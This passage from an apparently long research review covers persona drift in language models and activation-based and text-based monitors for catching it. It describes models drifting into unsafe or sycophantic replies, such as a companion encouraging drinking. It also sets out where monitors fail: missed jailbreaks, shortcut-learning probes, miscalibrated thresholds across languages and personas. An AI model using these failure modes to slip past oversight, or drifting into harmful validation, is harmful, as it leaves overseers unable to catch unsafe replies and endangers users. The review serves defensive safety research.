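Warmth may also vary mostly along a different direction. In Qwen, the third component had caregivers and counsellors at one end and hackers and spies at the other, with the default Assistant somewhere in between. A model could become much warmer along that component without moving far along the Assistant Axis. If the axis partly measures topic, a therapy conversation could lower the reading even when the model gives excellent support, so an alarm based on the axis could go off when nothing is wrong.

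The models in the drift experiment had no system prompt, so it's unclear what a supportive persona instruction would add. Its effect might fade over time. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites earlier work in which Llama 2 70B drifted from its assigned persona within eight rounds of talking to itself. Lu and colleagues note that this work attributed the drift to declining attention to the system prompt. *Persistent Personas?* also found that models with assigned personas became more like models without them as conversations went on.

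A companion app might gradually return to its default character in a practical conversation, especially one with tasks to complete. In an emotional conversation, the user's messages could push it away from that default. Testing this would require running the same emotional conversations with and without a supportive system prompt and measuring harm recognition at each turn.

### Long coding sessions

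Coding conversations kept Lu and colleagues' models near the Assistant end, but lasted at most 15 turns. In *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied 57 real sessions with coding agents, one of which ran to 9,643 steps. They copied each session at several points and asked the copy an unrelated personal question, such as its favourite programming language. They then discarded the copy so the question couldn't affect the rest of the session.

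A judge model scored the answers from 0 to 3. Saying that an AI has no personal preferences scored 3, while enthusiastically choosing Python scored 0. As a control, the researchers asked the same question after meaningless filler text as long as the real session. The drift gap is the control score minus the score after that session.

For one long session, 17 of 23 models had a gap of at least 0.30. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a gap of 0.83, while the gaps for Claude Opus 4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B were close to zero. Among newer models in a September 2026 extension, the gap was 1.20 for Claude Opus 5, 0.16 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 0.01 for GPT-6.

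The change usually came early and didn't keep growing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a gap of 0.68 after one step of the session and the same gap after 100. Compaction, in which the software condenses a long history to save space, made almost no difference, with an average change of −0.03 across 169 cases.

The size of the effect varies widely between judges. Across all 57 sessions, the average gap for Claude Sonnet 5 was 0.165 according to the main judge, but the averages from five judges ranged from −0.116 to 0.166. The ranking of the most and least affected models varied less. In the comparison of 23 models, every model continued a transcript that Claude had written, so some of the others may simply have picked up Claude's way of talking.

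*CONTEXTECHO* covers harmless changes in style, such as having a favourite programming language, and didn't test harmful requests or refusal. When told to output a single command with no introduction, four Claude models broke the rule 18 to 53 percentage points more often after a real session than after filler. That could break software that depends on the output, but it doesn't mean the models would be more willing to help with a crime.

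Ding and colleagues nearly restored the highest score by inserting a short reminder that the model is an AI with no aesthetic preferences. This is unsurprising, since the reminder almost gives the model the answer that the judge scores highly. Reminders in the same form about unrelated matters also helped, but much less. In Claude Sonnet 5, the average score was 1.54 with no reminder, 1.90 to 2.16 with the unrelated reminders, and 2.91 with the reminder about aesthetic preferences.

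Ding and colleagues kept the final question the same and changed only the conversation before it, and the answers still differed. The earlier conversation therefore affects how a model presents itself, even if the latest message is the best single predictor of its position on the axis, as Lu and colleagues report.

They also tried to reverse the change in Qwen 3 32B by steering it along the Assistant Axis at layer 32. This moved the projection back towards the Assistant end, but the answers didn't become more Assistant-like, and their score fell slightly. A model gets a high score mostly by denying that it has preferences, which may have little to do with the difference between an Assistant and a ghost. Still, a model can evidently have a normal projection on the axis without behaving like its default character.

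## Internal monitors for persona drift in deployed agents

A monitor that tracked only the Assistant Axis could have missed the drift that remained after Ding and colleagues steered Qwen 3 32B. Providers could also monitor the harm signal, the refusal signal, or a mismatch between the two. Which of these would catch an unsafe reply depends on how the persona caused that reply.

### What each reading would catch

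The table assumes that every reading works as intended.

| Cause of the unsafe reply | High harm at the request | High harm, low refusal | High refusal, helpful reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost recognition | Misses | Misses | Misses |
| Charitable reading | Mostly misses | Mostly misses | Misses |
| Weakened link | Catches | Catches | Misses |
| Blocked expression | Catches | Misses | Catches |
| Changed valuation | Catches | Probably catches | Misses |

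A low refusal reading means little by itself, because most requests are harmless and the model has no reason to refuse them. Alerting only when the refusal reading is low and the harm reading is high produces fewer alerts than using the harm reading alone, because it leaves out harmful requests that the model is about to refuse, but it can't catch anything the harm reading would miss. Checking the finished reply for a refusal would give the same result, but the internal readings are available before the model writes its first word.

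However, a monitor that dismissed the alert because it detected a refusal at the answer-start tokens would miss replies that later drift back into helping, as those in Bosco and Srinivasan's study did. It would have to keep checking as the model writes.

If the persona has stopped the model from recognizing harm, a monitor that relies on the model's internal harm signal will also miss it. A monitor that measures the persona might still catch the problem, and so might a separate classifier that reads the text.

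A persona reading could give a warning under any of the five explanations, since the persona comes before all of them causally. But it measures character rather than danger. The developer of a companion app has asked for a warm character, so an alarm for departures from the Assistant persona might be on all the time. Looking for changes from that app's normal behavior would be more useful.

### Persona readings before and after the reply

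Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025 to monitor and steer traits such as sycophancy. A persona vector is a difference-in-means direction for a single trait. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, used such vectors to warn people about the chatbots they were designing. They made vectors for traits including empathy, toxicity and sycophancy in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, then projected the activation at the last token of a user's system prompt onto each one to get a score for that trait before anyone had spoken to the chatbot.

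Karny and colleagues checked the scores against how strongly the prompts asked for each trait, not against how the chatbots then replied. In their user study, participants misjudged 11 of 15 traits, meaning that their judgments disagreed with the scores. If the scores don't predict the replies well, some of those participants may have been right. The interface also increased participants' trust in their chatbots, which is good only if the scores are accurate.

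A score can also look predictive just because it identifies the system prompt. Suppose three conversations under a candid prompt get sycophancy scores of 1, 2 and 3, and judges rate the replies 2, 1 and 2. Three more under a validating prompt score 7, 8 and 9, with ratings of 8, 7 and 8. The correlation over all six conversations is 0.95, but within each prompt it is zero. The score only distinguishes between the two prompts, and the developer already knows which one is in use. Because drift happens while the system prompt stays the same, a drift monitor needs to predict behaviour within one prompt, and a high correlation across many prompts doesn't show that it can.

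Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, tried to measure degrees of sycophancy instead of its presence or absence. They had a model answer a question neutrally, then rewrite its answer three times to be more sycophantic and three times to be less so. From the sparse features at layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, they kept those whose average activity never fell from one step to the next:

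$$\bar a_j^{(0)} \le \bar a_j^{(1)} \le \bar a_j^{(2)} \le \bar a_j^{(3)}.$$

They selected features for the opposite behaviour in the same way, then trained a simple classifier on both sets to label replies as sycophantic, neutral or opposed to the user. They report that their method matches or outperforms judgements by Gemini 2.5 models while using less compute.

An automated judge gave the neutral answers a median sycophancy score of 8, so a monitor that uses them as its baseline could treat a good deal of flattery as normal. Some of the selected features also respond to role-play, including one for characters who act formally or submissively. These features might be active whenever a model plays a deferential character, even if the character isn't encouraging anything dangerous. Any sycophancy alarm could also go off without dangerous encouragement, so it may work best as a reason to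 look more closely at the harm reading.

### Latent Guard

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao and colleagues turned their cluster comparison at the last instruction token into a detector called Latent Guard and tested it on successful jailbreak prompts. It correctly classified 75% of the persuasion prompts used against Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for the safety classifier Llama Guard 3. That gap is unusually large, but the researchers describe Latent Guard's performance across jailbreak types as comparable to Llama Guard's or better.

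These results show that a harm signal can persist in conversations where refusal has failed, which is where a monitor is most needed. They don't show how many alerts the detector would raise in ordinary use. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour*, the model's refusals caught more than this kind of internal reading did. The two findings don't conflict, because Zhao and colleagues included only jailbreaks that the model had failed to refuse.

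The 75% may not hold for other models either. A detector based on the harm reading that *HARC* measured in Llama-3.1-8B would have missed the persuasive rewrites but might have caught the persona attacks.

### What the probes in production detect

Google DeepMind and Anthropic both published work in January 2026 on probes for their commercial models. The probes are built to detect particular kinds of misuse and do not measure the model's persona.

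In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their findings informed the probes that Google has since deployed. The probe they selected flagged 0.7% of short, ordinary prompts and missed 8.6% of short attacks. It missed 26% of attacks when the harmful purpose emerged over several turns, and flagged 11% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. The multi-turn error rates may be the most relevant to a drift monitor, since persona drift also develops over many turns.

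A simple probe that averaged its score over the whole prompt missed 99% of attacks in very long prompts, because a few suspicious tokens hardly affect an average over hundreds of thousands. The selected probe, which averages over ten tokens at a time and uses the highest average, missed only 3%.

Anthropic's probe covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a linear probe that reads the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout each exchange. If the score passes a threshold, a separate classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 examines the exchange, and the system combines the two scores:

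$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}.$$

In a month-long trial, the probe sent about 5.5% of real traffic to the second stage, and 0.05% of all traffic was flagged for refusal. This two-stage setup uses about a fortieth of the compute needed to run every exchange through Cunningham and colleagues' original classifier.

*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent probe, built for agents, which monitored Reflection AI's model Beam as it reasoned and used tools. The researchers divided each session into chunks and labelled each one separately, so the probe could learn that a harmless refusal may follow a harmful request. The probe detected 93.1% of harmful chunks, compared with 72.7% for a text-only monitor based on the language model Kimi K3. Some of this advantage may come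 from training, since the probe learned from over a million chunks labelled in the same way as the test data. In Kramár and colleagues' tests, a text monitor based on Gemini 2.5 Flash had a slightly lower overall error than the selected probe (2.04% against 2.64%), though with wide margins of uncertainty.

These probes could catch a persona-induced failure in the subject area each one covers. Probes that keep running through the reply have an advantage over Latent Guard, which checks only the request. In *HARC*, the harm reading for persuasively rewritten requests rose only once the model was writing its harmful reply. A monitor that covers the reply may therefore catch cases where the model failed to recognize harm in the request, though only after the model has started to help.

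None of this covers a companion that encourages a user to keep drinking. For that, a provider would need to train a probe on labelled examples of harmful support, and repeat the work for every new model. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, offer a way to estimate the effort. They measured a probe's error as the chance that it ranks a harmless example above a harmful one, and fitted it as

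$$E(N, D) = E(N) + \big(0.5 - E(N)\big)\,\frac{B}{B + D\sqrt{N}}, \qquad E(N) = A\,N^{-\alpha},$$

where $N$ is the model's size in billions of parameters and $D$ is the number of labels. For telling true statements from false ones in Qwen2.5 models, $A$ is 0.15, $\alpha$ is 0.22 and $B$ is 3,400. By this formula, a probe on a model with 8 billion parameters would have an error of 0.32 after 1,000 labels and 0.14 after 10,000, and could never get below 0.095. Larger models need fewer labels and reach lower errors.

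The same two laws held for sycophancy, general harm and jailbreaks that included role-play, with different constants for each. In Wu and Wei's sycophancy task, the assistant always agrees with the user, and the probe has to detect whether the user's claim is false. A good score therefore shows that the model represents the falsehood while agreeing with the user, not that the probe can detect a wish to please. Wu and Wei used base models, so the constants may change for a chat model with a persona.

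### Readings whose meaning changes

A threshold that works in testing can fail when the persona changes. Gilg and colleagues call this a problem for activation-based monitoring, since their preference probe reversed its ranking of harmful and harmless content under an evil persona. The probe was trained on the Assistant's choices but still weakly predicted the evil persona's choices (correlation 0.24), even though the two personas' preferences were negatively correlated. It seems to have tracked the current character's preferences. A monitor that used dislike as a sign of danger would therefore give misleading readings for a character who likes dangerous things.

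A change of language can have a similar effect. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, published in November 2026, rebuilt the Assistant Axis of Qwen3-32B in 31 languages. Two independent versions of the English axis had a cosine similarity of 0.97. The cosine similarity between the English axis and those of the other languages ranged from 0.38 for Swahili to 0.91 for Spanish. English was the only language in which the model's default state was above the English threshold for activation capping.

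An alarm set at that threshold would tend to flag ordinary conversations in the other 30 languages as drifted. Projections were lowest in languages with few web pages, where models also tend to be less safe, so the low readings may partly reflect real risk. But an alarm that is on for nearly every Swahili conversation doesn't help identify the dangerous ones. Thresholds probably need to be set separately for each language. The researchers used machine translations that no person had checked, which could have exaggerated some of the differences.

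Probes can also learn the wrong thing from the start. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested probes trained on the last-layer activations of seven models. The probes were at least 98% accurate on new examples from the datasets they were trained on, but caught between 0% and 43% of the harmful requests in two unfamiliar datasets. The researchers then replaced the harmful parts of requests with harmless ones but kept the grammar, turning a question about making a bomb into one about making bread. The probes flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless sentences as harmful. Accuracy mostly recovered when the researchers rephrased the sentences, so the probes had been relying heavily on how people phrase harmful requests.

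These probes each learned from one harmful and one harmless dataset, which makes such shortcuts easy to learn. Kramár and colleagues included harmless security questions in their training data to discourage this. More varied data helps, but it may not be enough when safe and unsafe requests are very similar.

Schwarz (2026) tested that case in *The Entanglement Wall* with pairs of requests on the same topic, one harmful and one legitimate. Schwarz built harm directions in five models from ordinary harmful and harmless prompts and used them as probes, with thresholds meant to catch about 95% of harmful prompts. On 70 new pairs, the probes caught 94% to 100% of the harmful requests but also blocked 69% to 99% of the legitimate ones.

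Yet the harmful request scored higher than its partner in 83% to 93% of the pairs. This can happen because the scores vary with a request's topic as well as its harm. Suppose three harmful requests score 9, 6 and 4, and their partners score 8, 5 and 3. The probe ranks every pair correctly, but a threshold of 3.5, which catches all the harmful requests, also blocks two legitimate ones. A threshold of 8.5 blocks no legitimate requests but catches only one harmful one.

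Personas could easily add to this problem. If a supportive persona lowers every score by 2, an unchanged threshold will miss requests it used to catch, even if the model still separates harmful requests from harmless ones well. A provider could set the threshold for each system prompt by running a fixed set of matched requests under that prompt. Probes that Schwarz trained on matched pairs recovered the distinction in all three models tested, so the information was present. For a companion app, the pairs would have to concern the app's own risks, like the matched requests about drinking and walking.

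### False alarms when unsafe conversations are rare

Suppose a service has one million conversations, and 0.1% of them are unsafe. A monitor catches 90% of the unsafe ones and raises a false alarm on 1% of the rest.

| | Conversations | Alerts | No alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 1,000 | 900 | 100 |
| Safe | 999,000 | 9,990 | 989,010 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,890 | 989,110 |

Only 900 of the 10,890 alerts are correct, or about 8%. In general, if $\pi$ is the share of unsafe conversations, $t$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate, the share of alerts that are correct is

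$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1 - \pi) f}.$$

Catching all 1,000 unsafe conversations would raise the share of flagged conversations that are unsafe to only 9%, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to 47%. Kramár and colleagues therefore gave a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of a missed attack when choosing their thresholds.

Running a second check on each alert can also reduce false alarms. If it confirms 90% of the correct alerts and 5% of the false ones, 810 correct and about 500 false alerts remain, so 62% are correct. This only works if the second check doesn't make the same mistakes as the first. Cunningham and colleagues found less agreement between their probe's scores and a separate classifier's than between the scores of two separate classifiers, which is a good reason to combine a probe with a text monitor.

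Long conversations give a monitor more chances to raise a false alarm. With a 1% false-alarm rate per turn and independent errors, a safe 50-turn conversation would trigger at least one alert 39% of the time ($1 - 0.99^{50}$). Errors within one conversation are probably related, so the real figure would be lower, but a rate measured on single prompts still can't be applied to a whole conversation. Alfano and colleagues set their threshold to allow alerts on up to 5% of benign sessions, but those sessions were deliberately difficult, so the threshold should produce fewer false alarms in ordinary use.

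Persona drift may be harder to count than requests for weapons, because whether a companion has become too validating is partly a matter of judgement. The number of unsafe conversations and the error rates therefore both depend on the threshold reviewers choose.

### When only the provider can see the activations

Many companies build agents on models they can reach only through a provider's interface. These companies write the system prompt and know what the agent is for, but they receive only text. The provider can read the model's activations but may know little about the agent's users or purpose. The companies can ask the provider for internal readings, run an open-weight model themselves, or use a black-box monitor, which reads only the text and the agent's actions.

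Wang (2026), in *Nautilus Compass*, describes a black-box monitor for coding agents. It compares each user message with short descriptions of good working habits and of mistakes the user has flagged before, such as assuming that a program works without testing it. An embedding model turns the texts into vectors, and the monitor computes

$$s = \text{similarity to good habits} - \text{similarity to past mistakes},$$

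using the three closest descriptions of each kind. If a message scores 0.60 for good habits and 0.65 for mistakes, $s$ is −0.05, which is below the alert threshold of −0.032. The monitor then adds a warning to the agent's context.

On real coding sessions, the monitor ranked a drifting example as worse than a non-drifting one 83% of the time. On an artificial test set, its accuracy was no better than chance when the descriptions were abstract maxims, but rewriting them as concrete first-person actions raised it to 79%.

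The monitor scores what the user writes, so it can only predict risk, not detect whether the agent has misbehaved. This approach has some basis, since Lu and colleagues could predict a model's position on the Assistant Axis fairly well from the user's latest message. But two models that receive the same message would get the same score, even if one helps with something dangerous and the other declines.

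Ding and colleagues instead question a copy of the session and examine the model's output, which also requires no activations. They also measured features of the answers directly, such as hedging, expressive language and length. These measurements don't need a judge model, but they show how personally a model talks rather than whether it is safe.

Another approach is to compare an agent's actions with its purpose. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (Copty, Haiby et al., 2026) builds a profile of each agent from its organization's policies, its assigned role and its developer's instructions. The profile lists permitted tasks, tools and data, along with prohibited behaviour. A language model then checks the agent's actions against the profile. On more than 10,000 recorded agent runs, this check ranked a bad run above a good one 94.9% of the time, compared with 90.9% for AlignmentCheck,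 an existing monitor that looks for signs that someone has hijacked the agent's goals. The rate was 89.7% when the check used the agent's raw configuration instead of a profile.

Such a check could in principle catch failures that fit any of the five explanations, because it doesn't depend on why the agent went wrong. But it can miss harmful behaviour that the profile allows. If a companion's profile says only that it should validate the user, then encouraging nightly drinking fits the profile. In Copty and colleagues' system, an organization's policy overrides the developer's instructions, so a rule against encouraging self-destructive behaviour would take priority if the policy included one.

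### Responding to an alert

In the example, the monitor raises about 11 false alerts for every correct one. An automatic response is therefore worthwhile only if it does more than 11 times as much good in an unsafe conversation as it does harm in a safe one. This favours mild responses unless a second check has removed most of the false alerts.

Logging an alert is the mildest response. It doesn't interrupt anyone, and it lets a provider see whether a new model or system prompt has made alerts more common. But it doesn't help the user whose conversation triggered the alert, and conversations on companion apps can be intimate, so people may not expect a company to keep them.

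Human review can correct false alarms, but it is slow. At five minutes each, 10,890 alerts would take more than 900 hours. Another model would probably have to sort them first, as in Anthropic's two-stage system, with people reading only the most serious. Review is suited to cases like a companion that has been encouraging isolation for weeks, but it would come too late for a user who is in danger now.

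Re-prompting means adding a reminder to the conversation, which doesn't require access to the model's activations. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) compared five ways of reminding a model of its assigned persona in simulated conversations. All five slowed the drift without stopping it. Using a monitor only to decide when to repeat a fixed reminder was no better than repeating it on a schedule. Using the monitor's measurements to tailor the reminder to the behaviour that had drifted reduced drift the most.

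The goal in that experiment was to restore the model's persona, because it was supposed to keep playing a student. With an unsafe companion, repeating the original instruction to be warm and validating might make its behaviour worse. The reminder would have to restate the limits of the role, for example that caring about a user includes disagreeing with a dangerous plan. The wording also needs testing. In Wang's trial with six models, drift warnings significantly improved resistance to making things up but had no significant overall effect on three other behaviours. Refusal of destructive commands got slightly worse, perhaps because the warning described the behaviour it was meant to prevent.

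Capping requires access to the activations. It needs no separate alert, and a false alarm may do little damage because capping can redirect a reply without ending the conversation. But capping at the English threshold would alter ordinary conversations in other languages, and it wouldn't prevent unsafe behaviour that leaves the projection unchanged.

A provider can also stop the reply when Latent Guard detects an unsafe request, as Zhao and colleagues suggest in their slides for *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. Stopping makes sense for requests about weapons, where a partial answer could do great harm and a mistaken interruption delays a researcher. In a companion app, it could be dangerous even when the alert is correct, because a user who has just said they want to die needs a reply. A safer system would replace the companion's answer with one that takes the danger seriously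 and offers a way to reach a person.
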